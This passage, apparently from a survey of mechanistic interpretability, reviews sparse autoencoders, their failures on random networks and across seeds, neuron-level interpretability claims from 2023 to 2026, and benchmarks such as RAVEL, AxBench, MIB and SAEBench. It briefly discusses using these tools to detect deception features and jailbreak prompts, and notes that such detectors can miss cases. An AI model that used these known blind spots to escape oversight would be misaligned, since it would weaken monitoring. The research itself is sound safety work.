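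In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues reported that descriptions of their dictionary items scored higher on average than descriptions of neurons, random directions or the output of two older statistical methods, although the advantage almost disappeared in the model's last layer. In one of their causal tests, removing an item that responded to apostrophes mostly made the model less likely to predict "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English.

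A month later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reported extracting interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. It broke down the model's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which readers could browse online. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted millions of features. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 the same year. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia let anyone look up what individual features responded to.

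Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features so that they could check whether the model had any for deceiving people. This idea is known as enumerative safety.

Researchers had no known list of features to compare with, so they developed new SAE designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Barez and colleagues report, based partly on the benchmark SAEBench, that these gains did not reliably lead to better results in practical use.

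### High scores on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gave SAEs the same kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had given saliency maps. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the learned representations of individual tokens, while others were entirely random. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token, so a repeated token got a different input each time.

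A language model with 70 billion parameters described and scored 100 dictionary items from each SAE. The control scored close to chance, as expected. In the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

Text already contains rare, recognisable things, such as the word "Paris", and a network with random weights preserves much of that structure. An SAE can then learn a feature that responds only to "Paris", and a description of that feature will be very accurate. A feature for something abstract, such as irony, is harder to describe and may score lower, so the description score partly depends on how simple the feature is.

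Heap and colleagues found that SAE latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. They argued that a good average score cannot show that an SAE has found something the model learned, but they did not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Another team had found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

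Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer transformers in 2023, and their description scores differed clearly between the two. Heap and colleagues found a similar gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The 2023 result therefore made the scores seem more reliable for larger models than they were.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs, but the result confirms that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well while missing most of the true features.

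At least some researchers have changed their methods. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations. It counts a result only if that result beats 95 per cent of the results from comparison networks, which include untrained networks and networks trained on other equations.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

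Two dictionaries may contain the same items in a different order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs items one-to-one across the dictionaries to maximize their total similarity. They measured similarity by the angle between two directions, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated. They paired the items once by encoder and once by dictionary direction, and counted an item as shared if it had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, both times.

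By this standard, two SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, each with about 33,000 items, shared 42 per cent of their items. SAEs with 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared only 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs trained on the small model with different seeds, about 35 per cent of one SAE's items appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared items were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. A safety team that finds no item for deception in a dictionary therefore cannot conclude that the model has no such feature, because training with another seed might have produced one.

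The proportion of shared features depends on how the SAE is designed and trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the original kind of penalty, had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this penalty were more stable than those with the newer TopK design. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE can work well without reproducible features.

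Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's dictionary as one useful way to divide up activations rather than as the list of features a model truly uses. Two SAEs can have different dictionaries without conflict under the third definition of a feature, because each SAE has its own features, but under the fourth, at least one of the dictionaries must be incomplete or mistaken.

Even an item that appears with every random seed may be unreliable because of feature absorption. Suppose one item responds to words that start with S and another responds to the word "short". The SAE can use fewer items if the one for "short" also encodes that the word starts with S, so the general item does not activate on that word. This improves the sparsity score, but anyone who uses the general item to detect words that start with S will miss "short". An item that seems to detect deception could miss some kinds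 of deception in the same way.

### Testing SAEs on practical tasks

If an SAE finds the concepts a model uses, those concepts should help with tasks people care about. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) trained probes on SAE codes and compared them with other classifiers under difficult conditions. The SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

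In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters, so a probe could not rely on alarming words.

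They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new prompts because a probe that reads only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that reads every activation.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Perfect | Almost perfect (0.999, where 1 is perfect) |
| One SAE item | Could not fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe |
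| About 20 SAE items | Almost perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap for single items. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. On the training data, it scored only about 0.001 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, but on the new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered more for the new prompts than for the training data.

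SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before their main comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws with simpler methods.

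Smith and colleagues also criticised the usual practice of averaging description scores over all items. An SAE could have a high average score because most of its dictionary represented specific pairs of words, which are easy to describe, even if it relied mainly on a few items that nobody can interpret. They recommended giving more weight to items that are active more often.

The team gave SAE research a lower priority, an early step in the change of strategy that *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later explained. It suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not call them useless.

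### Replies from defenders

Marks, who had led the work on sparse feature circuits, argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe in the harmful-request experiment, because a classifier that depends on a few clear concepts does not necessarily generalise better. Marks thought a fair test would let people use their understanding of the SAE's features, for example by removing those that a classifier should ignore.

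Marks's team had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the SAE features related to gender, without using examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks agreed that the task was easier than it had seemed, but maintained that the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

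Another commenter argued that a probe trained on human labels will find the human concept of harm, whereas an SAE might find the model's own, slightly different concept. The SAE would then predict the labels less accurately, but researchers might learn more about the model from it.

These objections to judging SAEs by sparse probes are reasonable, but they do not explain why the probe on the reconstruction did worse on new prompts. That probe could use every item in the dictionary, so the reconstruction was missing some of what the model represented.

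The two sides agreed on more than their first exchange suggested. One of the DeepMind researchers compared SAEs to clustering methods, which sort data into groups that need not be uniquely correct. Marks replied that he had always treated SAEs this way, and accepted that people who had hoped for enumerative safety had more reason to be disappointed. Much of the dispute was therefore about which definition of a feature SAEs had been expected to satisfy.

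### Present uses and successors

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. Several later projects use them for discovery. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on representations of words and the probabilities that language models give them, to find specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses an SAE to interpret a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. An SAE's dictionary doesn't have to be complete or unique to be useful for discovery, since researchers can check each concept it suggests by other means. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) instead proposes improving SAEs by training each for a single domain.

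Other researchers changed what the dictionary has to reproduce. An SAE reconstructs a network's activations at one point, so it describes what the network represents there but not how the network computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input through a sparse code, so its items describe a step of computation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) concluded that transcoders are the better tool for interpretability.

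Cross-layer transcoders let each item contribute to the output of several later MLP blocks. Researchers can then replace all the MLP blocks in a model with the transcoder and trace how the items influence each other. Barez and colleagues note that when this was done in a model with 18 layers, the most likely next token was the same as in the original model on only about half of the prompts. For any one prompt, researchers can make the outputs match exactly by copying the original attention patterns and adding corrections for the remaining errors. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the items describe the original computation.

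Transcoders are closer to the fourth definition of a feature, a unit that the network computes with. But a transcoder can still imitate an MLP block's output while computing it differently, just as two versions of the toy network could give the same output with and without an intermediate sum.

### A package with an unsettled theory

SAEs spread much like the standardized package of theory and technique that Fujimura described in cancer research. The theory was superposition, and the technique, the SAE, worked on almost any network. Researchers could train an SAE with free software or download one from Gemma Scope. They could then study its latents or try to improve a score, both of which were "doable" problems in Fujimura's sense.

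The shared tools also made SAEs easier to criticise. Heap and colleagues used public models, training software and scoring methods to show that SAEs could score highly even on random networks. Their study and the one by Paulo and Belrose appeared only 16 months after the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. If every group had used its own methods and scores, such problems could easily have looked like one group's mistake.

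The comparison with cancer research breaks down because the techniques differ in what they could establish. Laboratories that sequence the same gene should get the same answer, even if they define "gene" differently. But when two laboratories train SAEs on the same model, they may get dictionaries with mostly different features, even if both SAEs score well on the same measures.

Sharing ready-made SAEs could even hide how much the seed mattered. One study matched features between SAEs from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and found that many corresponded. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the matches. Anyone who used only that collection could not compare SAEs trained from different seeds.

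A loose definition of "feature" was reasonable in 2023, when nobody knew what SAEs would find. It became a problem when researchers treated a high score as evidence for whichever definition they preferred. An SAE item that responds to deceptive text is a feature in the third sense simply because training produced it. To show that the model uses it to deceive, researchers have to intervene on it and compare the effect with that of other directions. By 2026 some researchers were also questioning whether superposition was a good reason to stop treating neurons as the unit of analysis.

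## How many neurons are interpretable? Answers from 2023 to 2026

SAEs became popular partly because neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. Two counts from 2023 found almost no interpretable neurons in language models. In October 2026, however, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nearly all the neurons in a modern model have a function people can describe. Cammarata had started one of the 2023 projects at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

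### Three counts and their rubrics

| Count | What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 (a one-layer transformer) | A person's explanation of each neuron, with up to 14 points for confidence, fit and specificity | The median neuron got 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 (GPT-2 XL) | How well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from a written description | About 1.7% passed by the most generous measure |
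| Cammarata, 2026 (Qwen3-32B) | How many jobs each "pole" of a neuron has | One main job: about 90%. Two related jobs: about 7%. Not yet understood: 2–4% |

In the Anthropic count, 0 points meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Cammarata bases the 2026 figures on "preliminary audits" and reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many older networks set negative activations to zero or close to it, so their neurons have only one pole that matters. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative because it is the product of two weighted sums. Before multiplying them, the neuron shrinks the first sum, called the gate, almost to zero if it is negative and leaves it nearly unchanged if it is large and positive. If the gate is 4, the activation is about 8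 when the second sum is 2 and about −8 when it is −2. The neuron adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts that pattern when it is negative, so it makes sense to describe the two poles separately.

But counting poles also gives a higher rate than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent and 90 per cent of poles had one main function, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main function at each pole. Even those neurons could have two unrelated functions, one for each sign.

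### Why the count rose

Part of the rise probably comes from changes in the models. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and Cammarata thinks later design changes meant to help deep networks learn also made neurons easier to interpret.

The tools improved too. One tool had listed several unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. The tool considered only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron often responded when the next word was "boat". To find out how much of the rise is due to better tools, someone would have to apply the 2023 rubrics to Qwen3-32B, or the newer audit to GPT-2 XL.

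The result also depends on how weak an activation researchers count. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Each of these neurons responds to one subject if researchers ignore weak activations, and to several related subjects otherwise. When Cammarata considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, although the samples were small.

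Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He calls this pattern recursive generalization and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. A researcher who defines a job by the text a neuron responds to would count at least two here, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", but one who defines it by how the neuron developed could count one.

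The second definition is riskier because people who know that a neuron responds to two things can usually think of a link between them. For example, a neuron that responded to rivers and dentists could pass as a bridge detector, since dentists also fit bridges. Watching a neuron develop during training is a better check, because the meanings might not appear in the order that the explanation requires. Cammarata says he has done this and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

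He puts little weight on the 90 per cent himself. He removed a score from the essay at one point, but early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He warns against optimising the number or relying on its exact value, and thinks why several things share a neuron matters more than how many neurons represent only one.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

The essay also argues that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread some famous examples. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of the *MIT Technology Review* report "We were looking at it wrong". Researchers can test this by checking whether the neuron also responds to V shapes that aren't part of cats or cars.

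Another example came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in these unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it, and they used the circuit to introduce superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature stored this way.

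Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. When researchers first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He improved the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons in the new version were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might use one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, the small versions should have combined unrelated things in one neuron instead.

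This is good evidence that a network of that size need not have tangled neurons. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because the old architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. Those messy layers also suggest that better tools alone do not explain the improvement. His evidence for the old architecture is that he followed the least legible neurons he could find, and they turned out to be growing into neighbouring concepts. Superposition can still occur, since Elhage and colleagues produced it in very small networks.

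### Sparse, describable and predictable

Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis. On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

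They first tested whether the model relies mainly on a few strong activations. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2.0, this rise would mean the model typically gave the right token about 6 per cent less probability. The change is fairly small, though an average can hide greater damage to particular abilities.

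Tigges and colleagues next asked whether people can describe a neuron's role concisely. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, rather than looking for what the texts that activate it have in common. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

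They included random directions in activation space as baselines. This check is important because Heap and colleagues had obtained high description scores from SAEs trained on random networks. If random directions had modes as tidy as those of neurons, tidy modes would not be a reason to prefer neurons as units.

In the last set of tests, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the researchers checked what the descriptions could predict:

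| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate strong activations token by token | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" is enough to separate passages about Denver from random ones, but that test would not show whether the neuron also fires for Utah. The 73 per cent is a share of the damage that a simulation could have repaired, not of all the damage. The writing task is more convincing, because a badly mistaken description would be unlikely to produce record activations.

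*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, instead defined a neuron's function by what it contributes to the model's answer. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of a Gospel, John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", although the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by when it fires. An automated description of when it fires did not mention the name.

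By this standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. This result does not correct the 2023 counts, which were mostly based on when neurons fire. An engineer using the "John" neuron to detect discussions of password cracking would still get false positives from discussions of the Bible.

### A smaller share but more neurons

Tigges and colleagues tested sparsity on only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), another group kept their limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. The share of neurons fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

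| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Whether larger models are "cleaner" therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons or the number. The number matters more for explaining a single prediction neuron by neuron, which would mean explaining 286,000 neurons for one token.

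The group also found that the original figure left out part of the model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts, but had not touched another expert that is always on. With that expert included, the same model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. It needed only 12 per cent when the group ranked all the neurons together rather than layer by layer.

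In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts tokens before the neurons receive them. The group had not yet checked the model that Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives. The group's title is also stronger than its evidence so far, because each neuron can be easy to describe even when many are needed. The 90 per cent estimate had not yet been tested directly.

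In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum writer testingthewaters objected that all such results depend on the texts researchers use. People want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, so a description that works on familiar text may help little. The writer proposed testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The proposal is reasonable because Smith and colleagues had found that SAE reconstructions lost more useful information on new kinds of prompt than on familiar ones.

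Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, returned to neurons before Goodfire did. As inneratom-ai points out, they showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

### Ninety per cent or less than 0.01 per cent

Cammarata's essay attracted far more attention than most interpretability research. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reported praise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and from an OpenAI researcher who called it a "major moment in scientific history". Some of this enthusiasm came from people with a business interest in the work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

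Academic and safety researchers were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University told *MIT Technology Review*, in *Media Monitor*'s paraphrase, that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism was fairer in October than it was three weeks later, after Tigges and colleagues published their tests. The second has held up better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, so the neurons' main advantage was that they needed no extra training.

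*Media Monitor* also reports a reply from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. His estimate does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because Cammarata counted the parts that people can describe, while Hilton judged how much of the computation they can explain.

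Suppose a researcher finds that, in the toy network, *a* detects sport and *b* detects law, and both descriptions are perfect. All the neurons are then interpretable, but the researcher could not tell from the descriptions that the output is 2*a* + *b*, or why sport counts twice as much as law. The descriptions leave out much more in a real model. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, 2,000 descriptions cover all of them, but a million weights determine how the first group affects the second. The 90 per cent figure also excludes attention heads, and the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of these.

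Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar point. He found the work interesting but not a major change. 商傳媒's *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, also reports his argument that approximating what each neuron does is not the same as understanding the whole network. One reason is that small errors can add up. If a description gets each step of a 50-step calculation right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole calculation right only about 8 per cent of the time.

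Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's figure is probably a rough judgement rather than a measurement, but it may be generous by the Alignment Research Center's standard. About 3 million parameters would make up 0.01 per cent of Qwen3-32B, and Hilton's group does not yet fully understand a model with 432 parameters.

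## Common benchmarks and evaluation protocols

The counts of interpretable neurons in 2023 and 2026 used different models, tools and rubrics, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was progress. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving everyone the same question and scoring method. Starting in 2024, researchers released several benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability, and in 2026 researchers proposed a general protocol for evaluating any interpretability method.

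### What a benchmark has to settle

A benchmark for interpretability has to settle four things:

- **The task**: which behaviour of which model researchers have to explain.
- **The interventions**: which activations they may change, and what values they may put in their place.
- **The baseline**: which simpler method a new one has to beat.
- **The right answer**: what to compare an explanation with.

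These choices depend on each other. In the toy network, *b* seems to matter if researchers replace it with zero but not if they replace it with its average, so the right answer depends on which intervention is allowed. *MIB* therefore fixes in advance which second input supplies the replacement values for each prompt.

The right answer is the hardest part of a benchmark to establish, because nobody knows the true circuits of real language models. Researchers have used circuits found by hand as the reference instead, although those circuits have known gaps.

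### Networks with a known answer

One solution is to use networks whose algorithm is known from the start, like the compiled transformers that Miller and colleagues studied. But most weights in a compiled network are zero and none of its features overlap, which makes it very unlike a trained network. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on trained ones.

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value on another input and penalised the network unless its output changed as it should under the algorithm. They also replaced the activations of unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, the unassigned components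 performed part of the computation. In the toy network, the first penalty would apply to *a* and *b*, and the second to *c*, which should have no effect on the output.

The weights of these networks are much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights are. On 16 of the networks, the search algorithm ACDC recovered the true connections clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which connections it can remove. An earlier comparison that relied mostly on circuits found by hand had not shown which of the two methods was better.

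Each network in the collection is tiny and runs only one algorithm, so Gupta and colleagues did not use the collection to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Setting components outside the intended circuit to zero sometimes changed the output, so that circuit is fully correct only for some interventions. The networks also had unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until they followed the algorithm perfectly. The small gradients may have handicapped subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these easy cases will not work on large models, but some failures may come from how they trained the networks.

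### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

For real models, researchers need another source of right answers. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities that a model already completes correctly. Suppose a researcher believes that a feature represents a city's continent. To test this, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but gives the feature the value it has in a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the same change, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

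The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the chosen attribute and one for leaving the others alone. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B on cities and other entities that the methods had not seen before:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% |
| Ordinary distributed alignment search | 56.5% |
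| A selection of single activations | 52.2% |
| A selection of SAE items | 48.6% |
| Replacing all the activations at that point | 40.5% |

The scores are further from success than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would score about 50 per cent. It would never change the chosen attribute, but it would also never disturb another. Intervening with the SAE scored slightly lower than that.

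A perfect score may also be impossible. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, which suggests that the model does not store them separately. The winning method also had an advantage because it was trained on the two goals that the benchmark scores. SAEs learn their dictionaries without information about which attributes matter, so their task is harder.

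*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting concepts in a model and steering its output toward them. It took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features for Gemma 2 models, and another language model wrote texts with and without each concept. In the steering test, a method had to make Gemma 2 bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response to an ordinary instruction. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

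| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE item chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE item chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

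Asking for the concept in a prompt steered the model best. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, another sign that a direction can reveal information without being a good way to control the model. High detection scores were also easy to get. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, probably because the generated texts contained obvious verbal clues.

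Choosing SAE features with labelled examples instead of descriptions greatly improved detection, so many of the descriptions must have been poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions often miss abstract concepts and that this partly explains the SAEs' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled SAE features with a supervised procedure, and their SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had averaged 0.615 in the original comparison. This is a good defence of SAEs as steering tools, but using supervision removes part of their original appeal, which was that they needed none.

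One of *MIB*'s two tracks uses the swaps from causal abstraction to test whether features match a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. On easy science questions, swaps in Gemma 2 succeeded 76 per cent of the time with distributed alignment search, 63 per cent with a selection of single activations and 54 per cent with SAE features. Across the tasks, SAE features were generally no better than single activations.

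In the same track, the right answer can be uncertain. The proposed algorithm for two-digit addition has a variable that records whether to carry a 1, but no method did better than chance at finding it in Gemma 2. The methods may have failed, or the model may add numbers without carrying, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

SAEs do worse than the best supervised methods on all three benchmarks, but the benchmarks are not fully independent. Atticus Geiger and Jing Huang worked on all three, Geiger helped develop distributed alignment search, and *MIB* includes part of *RAVEL*. The Google DeepMind team's finding that SAEs did not improve detection of harmful requests is useful evidence from outside this group.

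### Eight scores for one kind of tool

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) mainly compared SAEs with each other. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and measured each in eight ways. Some measures were familiar, such as loss recovered and description scores. Others were closer to practical tasks, such as removing gender-related SAE features to improve a classifier that guesses people's professions, as Marks's team had done.

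The rankings of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depended on the measure. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific concepts at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs. But at the usual levels of sparsity they ranked first on five of the eight measures, including several that test whether an SAE separates concepts. Researchers who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected what was probably the best design for many purposes.

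Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made individual items easier to describe, but in most designs they made it harder to remove one concept cleanly, perhaps because the larger dictionary split the concept among more items. Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the eight measures into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

One of their results seems to conflict with *MIB*. When a probe could use only a few numbers to detect a concept, every SAE clearly beat a selection of individual activations. This is probably because the two benchmarks restrict the baseline differently. A concept may be spread over hundreds of activations but concentrated in one SAE item. The item then has a large advantage if the probe may read only one number, but little or none if researchers may select as many activations as they like, as in *MIB*. The restricted probe may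 be more relevant to someone who wants to inspect a model by hand, and *MIB*'s test to an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour.

### Which method finds the best circuits?

The other track in *MIB* compares methods for finding circuits. Its creators noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help a model do a task, and finding everything that affects how it does the task, including components that make it worse. They therefore calculated the usual faithfulness formula for circuits of many sizes and summarised the results in two ways:

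- **The circuit performance ratio** is roughly the average faithfulness across sizes. Higher is better.
- **The circuit–model distance** is roughly the average distance between faithfulness and 1. Lower is better.

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size and another's have a faithfulness of 1. The first method does better on the ratio, where higher is better (1.5 against 1), and the second does better on the distance, where lower is better (0 against 0.5). Measuring the two goals separately is better than arguing about which one "faithfulness" means.

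The best method overall estimated the effect of each connection from gradients at several points between two inputs. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, its distance was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The benchmark also includes a small network with a known circuit, built the same way as those of Gupta and colleagues. For this network, the score measures how well a method ranks true connections above false ones, and a perfect score is 1.

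| Method | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Score on the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection directly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradients, with values from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradients, with average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Direct patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than chance at finding the known circuit. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two results come from different networks and the researchers used fewer examples for direct patching, which is slow. Still, it is a reason not to treat a good faithfulness score as proof that a circuit is correct.

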